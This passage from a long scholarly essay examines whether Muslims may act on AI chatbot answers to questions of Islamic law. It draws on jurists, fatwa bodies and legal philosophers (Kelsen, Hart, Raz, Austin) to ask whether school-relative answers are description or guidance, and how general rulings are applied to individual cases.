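Supporters of lay use often compare a language model to something jurists already accept, such as a human narrator. They argue that if a follower may act on a ruling that a reliable person relates to him, he may also act on a model's report, provided the model reports rulings reliably.

Faraz Rabbani, the founder of the Islamic teaching website SeekersGuidance, says in *What Is the Ruling on Relying on AI for Religious Answers?* that a transmitter must be upright as well as accurate, and that AI has neither sincerity nor accountability. Kutty (2025) similarly objects that AI cannot replace the chain of narrators through which Islamic knowledge goes back to the Prophet. He allows people to use AI to find information, but tells them to check its rulings against reputable sources.

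Whether a machine can be the reporter depends largely on why a narrator must be upright. If uprightness matters only as evidence that he is not lying or careless, extensive testing might give comparable evidence about a machine. If a religious report must come from a morally responsible person, no level of accuracy will be enough. Rabbani seems to hold the second view. The verse he cites (Quran 49:6) supports a weaker conclusion, since it requires believers to verify news from an evildoer, not to reject it. A scholar can verify a chatbot's report by checking the book, but a layperson who cannot do this is left with an unverified report, so for him the result is much the same as if the report had to be rejected.

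Al-Zaidi argues from scripture that a narrator need not be human. In the Quran, a hoopoe brings King Solomon news of the Queen of Sheba, and Solomon acts on it. Al-Zaidi also cites hadiths in which a camel complains about how its master treats it and a wolf tells a shepherd about Muhammad. He infers that people may learn from non-human sources and base religious duties on what they learn, if they know how to deal with such sources and check the information.

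The hoopoe is a weak precedent for a lay questioner. It reported something it had seen, not the content of a legal school, and Solomon was a prophet who, as Al-Zaidi himself notes, took steps to verify the report. The story counts against a rule that information from a non-human source is worthless, but it does not show that someone who cannot check the information may act on it.

A questioner who shares no language with his mufti may rely on an interpreter to translate the fatwa, and some jurists think that AI likewise only mediates between stored knowledge and the user. Al-Shehri replies that an interpreter conveys a fatwa that a human mufti has already fitted to the questioner's case, and may not alter its meaning. A chatbot may produce an answer that no mufti gave. His reply is convincing against a general chatbot, but weaker against a system that only translates an identified fatwa.

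The narrator comparison is somewhat stronger in Twelver law, since Sistani requires only that the follower trust a single reporter. But his *Islamic Laws* also requires a person who realises he has misreported a fatwa to correct the mistake if he can, when it would lead the listener to act against his religious duty. A machine cannot have this duty, so someone else would have to correct a chatbot's mistake.

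### A book that may rewrite itself

Comparing an AI to a book avoids the problem of uprightness, because nobody expects a book to be pious. In *Can Muslims Use ChatGPT for Fiqh Questions?*, Imam Farhan Siddiqi (2026) treats ChatGPT as the next stage after oral teaching, books and search engines. He allows Muslims to use it for research and learning, but not as a mufti.

The comparison assumes that a layperson may take a ruling from a book. Sistani allows this for a marja's own manual, which is written for lay followers. Al-Shehri, citing the Hanbalis Ibn Hamdan and Ibn Aqil, says that Sunni scholars allowed it only for people trained to understand legal books. So for him, the comparison supports the use of AI by scholars but not by laypeople. A collection of fatwas written for the public is arguably closer to Sistani's manual than to the technical works those Hanbalis had in mind.

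The comparison also assumes that the machine shows what the book contains. When al-Shehri tested chatbots, they produced supposedly word-for-word quotations from well-known Hanbali works, including Ibn Qudama's *al-Mughni*, but he could not find the passages in the books. When he pointed this out, the chatbot's reply contained an apology and an acknowledgement that the quotation was false. Quotation marks and a book's title therefore don't prove that a ruling comes from that book.

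According to Prothom Alo, Omar Amer put 30 religious questions to models such as ChatGPT and Bard for a master's thesis at a university in Mali. When asked about combining prayers in the rain, one model replied that combining is allowed only during travel and *hadana*, a family-law term for the care of children. A printed manual can also contain mistakes, as Ibn Abidin complained, but they stay on the page, where other scholars can find them. A model composes each answer afresh, and Al-Zaidi got differing answers when he repeated his questions to ChatGPT a week later.

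An index that takes the user to an existing fatwa is much closer to a book. Qatar's Ministry of Endowments offers one such service, Fatwa Chat, which searches more than 400,000 verified fatwas and replies through WhatsApp and Telegram, according to IslamOnline's *Katara Tech Forum 2026* (2026). It can refer new and complex questions to human muftis. A ministry official reported that 99 per cent of users were satisfied, but this figure does not measure how often the fatwa fitted the user's question.

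Fatwa Chat uses semantic search, which matches questions by meaning and so can find a relevant fatwa even when the wording differs. This helps people who write in dialect, but the search returns the most similar case, and al-Nawawi forbade someone who had only memorised a law book to answer from a similar case. If a user asks about mud on the road and the stored fatwa is about rain falling at the time of prayer, the two questions might be close enough to match, even though a Shafi'i and a Maliki would need different answers.

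Al-Shehri accepts a system that shows trustworthy scholars' fatwas on similar questions and composes nothing of its own. He thinks a layperson would benefit from it but would still need a mufti to decide whether a fatwa covers his case. Ahmad (2026), in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*, recommends that chatbots make every answer traceable to an identifiable source, label the school it comes from and tell users when they have no citation. These measures work best when the system displays the source passage and links to it, because a layperson can then compare the summary with the original even if he cannot judge the law.

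When a machine quotes and links to a fatwa, it also lets the follower rely on the mufti who wrote it, since the machine has only helped him find the ruling. The follower can apply the traditional test by asking whether that mufti is known for learning or endorsed by recognised scholars. When a model composes "the Hanafi school holds ..." from memory, the follower has no mufti to assess, and an accurate report looks the same to him as an invented one.

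### Why fatwa bodies reject the AI mufti

Fatwa bodies most firmly reject treating AI as a mufti, which would remove the need for a human author. Jordan's Iftaa' Department counts the mufti as one of the four pillars of a fatwa, along with the questioner, the incident and the ruling. A conference recommendation published by Qatar University calls AI unsuitable as a source of fatwas or as a mufti. Yeni Akit's *"Dijital müftü" fitnesine dikkat* reports that the Turkish scholars' union İttihadul Ulema has declared it impermissible to accept AI as a mufti or religious authority. The union warns against acting on information that has no verified chain and that no scholar has reviewed. This warning would also cover many school-relative answers.

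Al-Zaidi uses the word fatwa more loosely. He defines a fatwa by AI as a questioner getting the answer to a question of Islamic law through an AI application. This definition doesn't require a qualified jurist, so an accurate chatbot answer could be a fatwa, but he still restricts when a layperson may rely on such an answer.

Takhshid describes ijtihad as studying the sources, analysing them by established principles and relating the result to present conditions, and thinks a language model could conceivably do all three. A human mujtahid's conclusion is also only probable, so the possibility of error does not by itself rule out a machine. But she asks whether a model's answer would have *hujjiyya*, the authoritative force that obliges a follower to comply, even if the model performed every step.

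Sistani's conditions suggest that it would not, because a mujtahid whom people may follow has to be, among other things, an adult man, living, sane and dutiful. Takhshid adds that followers obey a marja' partly because they trust him personally. In 1891 Ayatollah Mirza Shirazi called for a boycott of tobacco to protest a monopoly Iran's rulers had granted to a British citizen. Takhshid doubts that a language model would have given such a ruling, or that anyone would have obeyed it.

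Even if an AI cannot be a mufti, a follower might still be allowed to act on its reports, since Ibn al-Humam's transmitters were not muftis either. Several scholars try to draw the line by purpose. Questions on Islam's *Is it permissible to ask religious questions to artificial intelligence?* permits people to ask AI questions to learn, but not to act on its answers as if they were a fatwa. Rabbani, in *Can I Rely on ChatGPT for Islamic Guidance?*, accepts ChatGPT for general orientation but not for rulings. This distinction is hard to maintain when the answer states what a school holds. A Hanafi who learns that his school forbids combining prayers in the rain has also learned how to pray on a rainy evening. In practice, the advice must mean that he should check with a scholar before he acts.

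### When the report is wrong

If a follower acts on a false report, he may have to repeat the act of worship, and someone may be to blame for the mistake. *Islamic Laws* has no rule specifically for worship based on a misreported fatwa, but it has a similar one for people who have acted without following a mujtahid. Their past acts are valid if they were in fact correct, or if they agree with the fatwa of a mujtahid whom the person could now follow. By that rule, a Twelver who prayed as a chatbot told him would not have to repeat the prayer if the instructions matched such a fatwa.

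If the instructions were wrong, whether the follower's worship stands depends on the mistake and on his excuse. According to Sistani, a person with a valid excuse for his ignorance, such as having relied on something he wrongly thought was authoritative, need not repeat an act of worship whose only defects lie outside its elemental parts. Someone at fault for his ignorance receives less leniency, but his act still stands if the mistake is of a kind that does not invalidate worship when made unknowingly, such as reciting aloud in a prayer that calls for whispering. Neither allowance covers an error in an elemental part.

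A user who relied on a chatbot could have a valid excuse if they sincerely believed it was an authoritative source. That excuse would be harder to accept from someone who had read a notice saying that the answers were not fatwas and might be wrong. Such a notice could therefore protect the developer while weakening the follower's excuse.

Al-Shehri argues that a questioner's blame depends on how he chose whom to ask. If he consulted a qualified mufti, he has done what God requires and bears no blame, even if the fatwa is mistaken. If he consulted someone whose religion and learning he had no reason to trust, he did wrong even if the answer was right. Al-Shehri puts AI in the second category. His argument concerns whether asking was a sin, while Sistani's rule concerns whether the resulting act is valid, so a follower might be at fault for consulting a chatbot and still have prayed correctly.

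This makes it unclear who bears the sin that the hadith places on whoever gave the ruling. *«السلطة الدينية الخوارزمية»*, a column in the Saudi newspaper Okaz, notes that a machine bears no religious responsibility, and finds no clear legal answer yet on whether the company, the user or an agent should answer for its mistakes. Prothom Alo describes the same uncertainty about who is responsible when a wrong ruling breaks up a marriage. Ahmad thinks that automation spreads responsibility across developers, institutions, the models themselves and the people who select the data, and leaves users with nobody to appeal to.

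Some of these parties have more control than others. An institution that puts its name on a fatwa service has vouched for it, like the well-known scholar whose endorsement al-Nawawi accepted. It would be reasonable to hold the institution responsible for careless supervision. Al-Zaidi wants scholars to review such a system's answers periodically and to have it reprogrammed or withdrawn if it goes wrong. The developer of a general chatbot usually hasn't vouched for it in this way, but knows that people ask it religious questions and can decide how it responds.

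Sistani requires a reporter to correct his own misreport if possible, but not to tell people that a mujtahid has changed his fatwa. A party responsible for an AI's reports would presumably have the same duty. Al-Shehri likewise counts it in a human mufti's favour that he can retract an error and inform the questioner. A service that keeps a record of its conversations could send a correction to everyone who received the wrong ruling. Without a record, it could only correct its future answers, and people who had already acted on the wrong ruling would not find out.

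## Whether "according to the Hanafi school" keeps an answer descriptive

Several scholars let laypeople use AI to learn about Islamic law but not to obtain rulings. An answer that begins "according to the Hanafi school" seems permitted, since it describes what certain jurists hold without instructing anyone. Philosophers of law have long argued about sentences like this. A law lecturer, for example, tells people what they must do without ordering them to do it, and perhaps without thinking that they should.

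### Kelsen's descriptive "ought"

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) distinguished legal norms from statements about them. A parliament creates a norm when it enacts that drivers must stop at red lights. A textbook writer who says "drivers must stop at red lights" describes that norm without creating one, and her sentence is true or false depending on what the law is. Kelsen thought that her sentence describes what *ought* to be done, so she uses "ought" in a descriptive sense. As Carpentier's encyclopedia entry *Legal Statements* explains, he rejected the more obvious view that her sentence reports an event, such as a vote in parliament.

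This puzzled many of Kelsen's readers, including the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. When Hart visited him at Berkeley, he suggested that the author only mentions the parliament's words, as if in quotation marks. Kelsen replied that she states what the words mean. Hart also compared her to an interpreter in a German prison camp. An officer orders the prisoners in German to stand up, and the interpreter says "Stand up!" in English, using the words to convey the officer's order rather than to give one. Eugenio Bulygin, another legal philosopher, objected that an interpreter's job is not to describe the order.

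Bulygin's objection is fair, but it makes the comparison more relevant to a lay follower. The interpreter has no rank and commands nobody, but the prisoners still learn from him what they have to do, and they would be unwise to stay seated just because the order isn't his own.

Kelsen's account of where an "ought" comes from starts with David Hume's principle that facts alone can't establish what one ought to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* gives the example of a Californian statute, which is valid because the state's constitution authorises it. The state's constitution is valid because the US Constitution authorises it in turn. Nothing in the law authorises the US Constitution, so anyone who treats American law as binding has to presuppose that the Constitution is valid. Kelsen called this presupposition the basic norm. He thought religion had the same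 structure, with "one ought to obey God's commands" as its basic norm.

Kelsen considered the presupposition optional. An anarchist can reject it and still, as a professor of law, describe the law as a system of valid norms. An atheist can describe Hanafi law in the same way. Most believers would reject this relativism, because they think God's commands bind people whether or not they presuppose anything. But they can agree with Kelsen that a person can describe a duty without acknowledging it.

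### Hart's two points of view

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that a social rule involves both regular behaviour and acceptance, which means that members of the group guide themselves by the rule and criticise people who break it. Someone who accepts a rule takes the internal point of view, and someone who only observes that others accept it takes the external one. In the chapter *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart writes that the insider typically says "It is the law that ...", while the observer says "In England they recognize as law ...".

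"The Hanafi school holds ..." closely resembles the observer's sentence. Carpentier notes that Hart allowed for two sorts of external statement. Some only record behaviour, such as "people in this country stop at red lights", while others report that people regard the red light as a reason to stop. A statement of Hanafi doctrine is closer to the second sort. The statement that the school does not allow combining prayers because of rain would remain true in a town where most Hanafis did so, because it concerns what the school's jurists treat as settled, not what worshippers do.

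Hart added that an advanced legal system has a *rule of recognition*, the test officials use to decide which rules are law. Ibn Abidin's instructions for finding the relied-upon opinion serve a similar purpose in the Hanafi school. An outsider can learn such a test and apply it correctly without accepting the rules it picks out.

### Raz's vegetarian friend

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz drew attention to statements that do not fit neatly into either of Hart's categories. *Detached Statements* (McBride, 2017) quotes his best-known example in full. Raz, who eats meat, goes to a dinner party with a vegetarian friend and tells him, "You should not eat this dish. It contains meat." Raz is telling his friend what ought to be done from a vegetarian's point of view, without believing or claiming that the meat gives his friend a reason to avoid the dish.

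Raz called this a detached statement, one about what a person ought to do from a viewpoint the speaker need not share. If a vegetarian guest said the same words to express her own view that people should not eat meat, she would be making a *committed* statement.

Another of his examples is closer to a chatbot's situation. An Orthodox Jew who knows little about rabbinical law asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in it, "What should I do?", and the friend tells him. Both understand that the answer gives the Jewish position, not the Catholic's own opinion. The same understanding underlies Anthropic's guidance that Claude may explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot.

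Carpentier stresses that detached statements do more than report other people's beliefs. The vegetarian is supposed to use the remark in deciding what to eat. A lawyer's advice is also meant to guide the client, even if the lawyer thinks the law is foolish. On Raz's account, then, a speaker can guide someone by a standard without endorsing it. The words "according to the Hanafi school" show that the speaker may not endorse the ruling, but the speaker may still be offering guidance.

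Raz uses no such prefix in his remark at the party and relies on his friend to know that he eats meat. A chatbot's user may have no comparable knowledge, and might take a bare "you may not combine them" as a claim about what God forbids. The prefix is worth including because it prevents that misunderstanding.

Not everyone accepts Raz's category of detached statements. Kevin Toh's *Raz on Detachment, Acceptance and Describability* (2007) defends Hart against the charge that he cannot account for them. According to Carpentier, Scott Shapiro thinks that a statement made from the legal point of view only describes that point of view and has no normative force of its own. If Shapiro is right, any guidance in "the Hanafi school forbids it" must come from the situation in which someone says it, not from its meaning.

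### The follower's syllogism

Suppose that a Hanafi at home on a wet evening asks a model whether he may combine the sunset and night prayers. The model replies that the Hanafi school forbids this to everyone except pilgrims on the hajj. His reasoning then has four steps, in which X is combining the prayers and C is rain at a time when he is not on the hajj:

1. The Hanafi school forbids X in circumstances C.
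2. I am bound to follow the Hanafi school.
3. I am in C.
4. So I must not do X.

The model's answer contains only (1). The user already accepted (2) through taqlid before he asked. Step (3) can require a jurist's judgment, but here he only has to know where he is and look out of the window. The argument is consistent with Hume's principle because (2) is already a statement about what he ought to do. Without (2), no duty would follow even if he learned all of Hanafi law.

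McBride's analysis of the Catholic expert helps show why the word "bound" in (2) matters. McBride rejects reading the expert's answer as "if you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you ought to do this", because people could then create duties for themselves merely by forming intentions. On that reading, a man who intended to be a serial killer ought to murder several people.

McBride instead applies the "ought" to the whole conditional "if you intend to follow Orthodox Judaism, you do this." The man can comply by doing what the expert described or by no longer intending to follow Orthodox Judaism. Both satisfy the requirement equally, because it only requires him to be consistent.

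If McBride is right, a user who only *intends* to follow the Hanafi school cannot conclude (4). He can conclude only that he must either pray at the separate times or give up following the school on this point. To conclude (4), he must also have the duty stated in (2). Some people who call themselves Hanafis believe something weaker than (2), since Sunnis who accept *takhayyur* may borrow another school's ruling.

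### The case for calling the answer descriptive

Step (1) is true if and only if the school's relied-upon opinion forbids combining prayers because of rain, which a reader can check in Ibn Abidin's gloss. Its truth does not depend on God's view of the matter, so a Shafi'i who thinks the Hanafis are mistaken should still agree with it, and an atheist can assert it sincerely. Neither could sincerely say that the user must not combine his prayers, unless they meant it as a detached statement.

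Naming the standard also changes what a listener can infer about the speaker. In *Quasi-Expressivism about Statements of Law*, Finlay and Plunkett (2018) point out that "You ought to feed your enemy arsenic" suggests that the speaker favours doing so, while "In order to poison your enemy without detection, you ought to feed them arsenic" does not. They explain that people normally leave an aim unstated when they share it, so a speaker who leaves it out sounds as though she shares it.

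They add that a speaker sometimes leaves out the standard even though her listener plainly does not share it. She talks *as if* he did, and so demands that he accept it. A model that told a Maliki "you must not combine your prayers" would be demanding that he accept the Hanafi standard. If it told him "the Hanafi school forbids it", he could reply that he is a Maliki.

A defender of the descriptive reading can also point out that the user supplies (2). Similarly, a traveller who has to be in Cairo by noon may conclude from a timetable that he must take the eight o'clock train, but the railway company has not told him to go to Cairo.

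A statement of fact can affect what someone does without becoming an instruction. The British philosopher Austin observed in *How To Do Things with Words* that giving people plain information almost always affects what they do, and that a statement can have any number of such effects and still be true or false. People act on weather reports and price lists, for example, but that doesn't make them guidance.

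These arguments show that a model that asserts (1) has not vouched for the Hanafi school or asserted (4). But they mostly concern what the sentence means, and a person who says something true about a school may also be doing something else by saying it.

### The case for calling it guidance

Austin distinguished three kinds of act that a speaker may perform with a single utterance:

- The *locutionary* act is saying words with a certain meaning.
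- The *illocutionary* act is what the speaker does in saying them, such as informing, warning, advising or ordering.
- The *perlocutionary* act is what the speaker brings about by saying them, such as persuading, alarming or deterring someone.

In one of J. L. Austin's examples, a man says "Shoot her!" to another man. In saying it, he urges the other man to shoot, and by saying it, he may persuade him to. A speaker can use the same words to perform different illocutionary acts. "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or only a description of the scenery.

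The bull example is a problem for the view that "according to the Hanafi school" keeps an answer descriptive. "There's a bull in the field" is true whenever there is a bull in the field, whether the speaker is describing the field or warning someone. Its truth conditions therefore cannot determine whether it is a warning. If a walker with his hand on the gate asks whether he can cross, and a farmer answers "there's a bull in the field", the farmer is warning him.

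The Hanafi user is in a similar position to the walker. He has said that he is a Hanafi, that it is raining and that he wants to know whether he may combine his prayers, so the conversation already includes steps (2) and (3), and he is asking about (4). "The Hanafi school forbids it" answers his question only if he takes it to mean "no". The reply would be irrelevant if it were not an answer to "may I?"

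Finlay and Plunkett explain how this can happen even if the sentence is purely descriptive. In their theory, "it is the law that ..." means that a rule meets the tests of a particular legal system, and the practical force comes from the context. If a speaker tells someone that a rule belongs to a system he accepts, she gives him information that will reliably motivate him, which Finlay and Plunkett regard as a recommendation to comply. Accepting a system, in their sense, doesn't require a considered theory of why it deserves obedience. People who follow rules out of self-interest or by instinct also count, so this would include a man who prays as a Hanafi because his parents did.

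They also caution that naming or omitting the system is only a rough sign of how the speaker means the statement. Professional thieves may discuss property law without ever saying "according to the law of this country", although none of them accepts it as a guide and they only want to know what to hide from the police. A speaker should also be able to name the system and still give advice, as a lawyer does when telling a client in London that "under English law you have to disclose this".

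On this view, the model recommends that the user comply with Hanafi law *as a Hanafi*. It does not recommend Hanafi law itself, just as the lawyer does not endorse the disclosure rule. This guidance is limited, but it is what a committed Hanafi asked for.

### Can a machine advise anyone?

One might object that a language model performs no illocutionary acts, because it has no intentions and doesn't know what the user believes. Austin gives this objection some support. He thought that a monkey that makes a noise indistinguishable from the word "go" has not uttered a word, let alone given an order.

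However, the objection does not support the descriptive reading, because Austin counted stating and informing as illocutionary acts, alongside warning and advising. If a model's output is like the monkey's noise, the model has not described the Hanafi school either. A developer who says that the model "only informs" users has accepted that its sentences can count as acts, whether the model's or those of the company that runs it.

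The argument that the reply is guidance also does not depend on any claim about the model's mind. Austin thought that a judge should be able to tell which illocutionary acts a speaker performed from hearing what was said. A judge of this conversation would hear that the Hanafi mentioned his school and the weather, asked "may I?", and received a reply that fit all three.

An objection about standing is harder to answer. Austin held that many acts fail if the wrong person attempts them. On a desert island, one castaway cannot order another to collect wood unless the other has accepted his authority. Austin distinguished cases where the right kind of person lacks the required position from cases where something of the wrong kind is involved, such as appointing a horse as consul. An untrained man who issues fatwas lacks the position, but study might give it to him. For jurists who require a mufti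 to be a sane adult, a machine is more like the horse. If only a qualified human can give a fatwa, a fatwa from a machine is void, however accurate its wording.

Austin extended this to advice, saying that whether advice is good or bad does not arise when the speaker is not in a position to advise on the matter. A critic of the guidance reading could therefore say that the model's answer is void as advice and valid only as information. But a warning requires much less standing than a fatwa, which only a qualified person can give. Any passer-by who has seen the bull can warn the walker. Passing on a school's well-known ruling seems closer to the warning, and Sistani lets Twelvers learn a fatwa from any one person whose word they trust. The model's answer can therefore be advice even if it fails as a fatwa.

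Even if philosophers agreed that the model had only given information, the user might still pray at the separate times because of it. Austin noted that a speaker may produce an effect he did not intend, or even intended not to produce. In his example, a speaker deters someone by telling them, "perhaps guilelessly yet opportunely", what the consequences of an action would be. A developer can disclaim any intention to guide users, but philosophy cannot settle whether users are guided anyway, because that depends on how they respond.

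### Four people with the same question

The descriptive reading is right about what the sentence means, but the reply still works as guidance in the Hanafi's conversation. The descriptive and guidance readings give different results for other users. Suppose four people type the same question, "Can you combine the sunset and night prayers because of rain in the Hanafi school?", and receive the same accurate "no".

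| Who asks | Does he or she accept (2)? | Use of the answer | What the reply does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A student before an exam | Irrelevant | To write it in the exam | Informs |
| A comparative lawyer | No | To compare the schools in an article | Informs |
| A committed Hanafi | Yes, before asking | To decide how to pray tonight | Informs and, if the context is clear, advises |
| A believer looking for the easiest ruling | Only if he likes the answer | To decide which school to follow tonight | Informs him of an option, which he rejects |

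The student may also be a Hanafi. If he remembers the answer on a rainy evening a month after the exam, it will affect how he prays. Austin would call this a perlocutionary effect of the reply, even though nobody advised him. His case supports the descriptive reading because the later effect does not change what the reply was when he received it.

The lawyer might write in her article that "a Hanafi must wait for the night prayer". This statement is detached because she uses "must" without accepting the rule, but she is not advising any Hanafi. McBride notes that Hart discussed academic lawyers who use detached statements to describe their own legal systems or foreign ones. A detached statement can therefore be a scholar's description or a lawyer's advice to a client, so calling a chatbot's answer "detached" does not show which it is.

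If the committed Hanafi typed only the question, the model has no more evidence about him than about the student. Austin allowed that when neither the speaker nor the circumstances make the force of an utterance clear, the hearer may be free to take it as one act or another. The Hanafi who takes the answer as advice is not misreading it, but he cannot insist that it was advice. The model could remove the doubt by asking why he wants to know.

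While the committed Hanafi starts with (2) and asks for (1), the fourth believer, the shopper, collects a version of (1) for each school and then decides which version of (2) to adopt. The Hanafi "no" does not bind him, since he can satisfy McBride's conditional by dropping his intention to follow the school. He then asks about the Shafi'i school and gets a "yes".

This makes an answer that lists all four schools less neutral than it looks. The lawyer reads such a list as a survey, but the shopper needs only one "yes" in it, so for the shopper it works much like the answer "you may". Muslims who accept *takhayyur* may see nothing wrong with this. Those who think a layperson should keep to one school would say the model has helped him evade a duty, even though every line of the list was accurate.

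A developer usually cannot tell which of the four is asking, but can know what the service is for. A printed notice saying "There is a bull in the field" is a warning if the farmer fixes it to the gate, even though he doesn't know who will read it. The same sentence in a guide to the local landscape might be description. An app that invites Muslims to ask about their worship is like the farmer in that it offers its answers as guidance. A general chatbot is somewhere in between, because students, lawyers and worshippers all use it. The descriptive reading is therefore more plausible when a general chatbot answers a bare question than when a religious app does, or when either answers a user who has described his own situation.

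### A mufti who says "in our school"

The wording alone can do little to keep an answer descriptive, even when a human gives it. For example, a Hanafi might ask his local mufti whether he can combine prayers because of rain, and the mufti might reply, "In our school, you can't combine them." Ibn al-Salah recommended this kind of wording, but Ibn al-Humam would have expected the man to act on the answer.

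Naming a school is not enough to keep an answer descriptive. If it were, the mufti's reply would be descriptive too, as would a large share of the answers Hanafi muftis have given since their school came to regard them as transmitters. Hardly anyone who has consulted a mufti would accept that they received only a fact about legal history.

The man receives guidance whether or not the mufti says "our school". A defender of the descriptive reading might disagree, because by saying "our" the mufti takes Hart's internal point of view and shows that he accepts the school's rules, whereas a model says "*the* Hanafi school". But suppose the man asks a Shafi'i mufti who knows Hanafi law well. The mufti tells him, "In *your* school, you can't combine them", and then goes off to combine his own prayers. He is in the same position as Raz's Catholic expert. The Hanafi has still received an answer he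 can act on, even though this mufti isn't committed to the Hanafi school's rules.

The mufti and the model may therefore both give guidance in almost the same words, but they differ in other ways. The mufti has a recognised qualification, which is why his answer can count as a fatwa, and he is answerable for it. He also goes beyond (1) when he says "*you* can't", because he is telling this particular man that the rule covers him, and so he takes responsibility for steps (3) and (4) as well. If the man mentions that he is calling from Muzdalifa during the hajj, the same mufti, relying on the same school and books, will tell him that he may combine the prayers.

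## From the general rule to one person's case

When a mufti tells a particular man that he may not combine his prayers, he applies a general rule to one person's circumstances. Many contemporary jurists believe this step is what makes an answer a fatwa. Ibrahim Negm, who heads the secretariat of a worldwide association of fatwa bodies, told Malaysian students that a fatwa states the ruling on a specific incident, according to the Egyptian news site Sada Elbalad. In *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Issuing Fatwas*, an article on the website of Jordan's Iftaa' Department, Al-Sharif (2026) writes that applying a ruling to a specific reality distinguishes a fatwa from other scholarly work. However, al-Shathri's definition of a fatwa mentions no particular case.

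Ibn al-Humam distinguished fatwas from reports by whose conclusion the questioner hears. That test and one based on whether a ruling is applied to a particular person's case can give different results. A mujtahid who writes a chapter on praying in the rain states his own conclusions but applies them to nobody. A village mufti who has never derived a ruling, and who tells a farmer that last night's prayer was valid, applies another man's conclusion to the farmer's case. For Ibn al-Humam, only the mujtahid is a mufti. If a fatwa is the application of a ruling to someone's case, the village mufti has given one, but the mujtahid's chapter contains none. Ali Gomaa, a former Grand Mufti of Egypt, similarly distinguishes the jurist, who derives rulings from the evidence, from the mufti, who studies the actual situation.

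Legal theorists call part of this work *tahqiq al-manat*. The *manat* is the fact on which a ruling depends, and *tahqiq* means establishing that it is present. Once a jurist has traced the ban on wine to intoxication, somebody must still find out whether the drink in a particular bottle intoxicates, which they cannot learn by reading.

### The stages of issuing a fatwa

Sada Elbalad reports that Egypt's current Grand Mufti, Nazir ‘Ayyad, lists four stages in issuing a fatwa. A mufti first forms an accurate picture of the case, then classifies it in legal terms, applies the ruling to the facts, and considers the consequences for the individual and for society.

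Gomaa writes in *مراحل صياغة الفتوى*, an article on how muftis formulate fatwas, that the questioner has the main burden of describing the case. But the mufti should ask about time, place, persons and circumstances, because rulings vary with them and questioners often confuse them. If the mufti misunderstands the case, his fatwa answers the question as he understood it and may not fit what happened.

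To classify a case, the mufti decides which part of the law it belongs to. Gomaa's example is a transaction, which might be a contract named in the law books or a new kind. An error in classification carries through to the fatwa, and Gomaa thinks some disagreements between muftis arise because they classify cases differently. Jurists wrote books of legal distinctions to help with this. Al-Qarafi compiled 274 distinctions, and Islamic Law Blog's *Al-Qarāfī on the Importance of Legal Maxims and Distinctions in Jurisprudence* (2019) explains that such works contrast pairs of maxims or cases that people often confuse.

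Gomaa then separates two steps that ‘Ayyad's list combines. In Gomaa's third stage the mufti finds the ruling, and in the fourth he applies it to the facts (*tanzil*, literally "bringing down"). Before issuing the fatwa, the mufti checks that it would not defeat the purposes of the sharia or contradict a definitive text, a consensus or a settled legal maxim. If it would, he has to revise it.

A school-relative answer supplies the result of Gomaa's third stage. It can be perfectly accurate, and the other stages may still be undone.

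The last stage can change what happens to a person even when nobody disputes the rule. Ramadan al-Sawi, a vice-president of al-Azhar University in Egypt, gave the same Malaysian students the example of Umar, the second caliph, and the penalty for theft in a year of famine. Jurists usually explain that Umar did not carry out the penalty because hungry people were stealing to eat. Umar was acting as a ruler deciding on punishment, not as a mufti giving a fatwa, but a mufti also has to decide whether to apply a known rule in a particular case.

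### Two men who asked about fasting

The best-known support for the idea of application is a hadith, *Sunan Abi Dawud 2387*. A man asks Muhammad whether someone who is fasting may embrace his wife, and Muhammad permits it. Another man asks the same question, and Muhammad forbids it. The narrator, Abu Hurayra, adds that the first man was old and the second was young.

Suppose the young man had met the old man on the way and asked him what Muhammad had said. Even if the old man had repeated the answer word for word, the young man would have gone home with the wrong ruling. Neither man mentions his age in the story, but Muhammad could presumably see it. A language model that received the same typed question from both men would have no way to tell them apart.

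Even a rule that includes its conditions must be applied to a particular person. One could object that the hadith only shows that the first answer was an incomplete rule. The complete rule would be that old men may embrace their wives while fasting and young men should not, and anybody could report that. Abu Dawud's collection suggests a similar rule by placing the hadith in a chapter on why the act is disliked for a young person. The objection has some force, because jurists have turned many individual answers into rules with conditions, and a good reporter includes the conditions. But somebody must still decide whether a man of forty-five counts as young. If the real concern is self-control, as seems likely, his age is only a clue, and a longer rule would need further conditions that depend on facts about the man.

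### Al-Qarafi on custom

Al-Qarafi held that rulings based on custom must change when the custom does. *Importance of Context in Religious Fatwas*, on Akram Nadwi's website, translates al-Qarafi's advice that muftis take account of whatever becomes customary and disregard whatever falls out of use. If the questioner comes from another region, he says, the mufti should ask about the custom there and base his answer on it, rather than on the custom of his own town or what his books record. Al-Qarafi calls persistently adhering to transmitted texts a way of going astray in religion.

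Two people might, for example, agree on a price of "a hundred pounds" and later quarrel about what the buyer owes. The phrase means a different sum in Cairo than in London. A mufti who used an Egyptian manual's value for the pound to settle a Londoner's debt would quote the manual correctly but get the amount wrong.

Ibn al-Qayyim, a fourteenth-century Hanbali, passed on al-Qarafi's advice and compared a mufti who ignores custom to a physician who uses one medical book to treat patients from every country and climate. He thought such a mufti did even more harm than the physician.

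This is a problem for anyone who regards reporting as the safe alternative to giving a fatwa. Al-Qarafi criticizes a man who passes on exactly what the books contain, and on a question that depends on custom, that exactness causes the error. Hanafis have reason to agree. *The Importance of Considering Custom in Issuing Fatwa* (Al-Fijawi, 2017) explains that Ibn Abidin also required a mufti to know the custom of his people and place. A model that gives only an old Hanafi ruling on such a question therefore leaves out part of the Hanafi position.

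*Irsyad Usul al-Feqh Siri ke-31*, from the office of the mufti for Malaysia's federal territories, distinguishes fixed rulings from changeable ones. Local habit could not change the number of daily prayers, for example, so al-Qarafi's warning applies much more to contracts, maintenance and the meaning of spoken words than to ritual. Negm writes that online fatwas cross borders easily, but their application still depends on the place, its laws and customs, and the condition of the person asking. He also complains that websites republish old fatwas without explaining the circumstances that produced them.

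### Three prompts

Answers that open with the same phrase can require very different amounts of application. In the table, each user asks a model about Hanafi law.

| The user's question | A possible answer | What the answer does |
|---|---|---|
| What does the Hanafi school say about combining prayers in rain? | According to the Hanafi school, rain is no reason to combine prayers. | States a rule |
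| I am Hanafi and it is raining. May I combine? | According to the Hanafi school, you may not combine them tonight. | Applies the rule to facts that the user has given |
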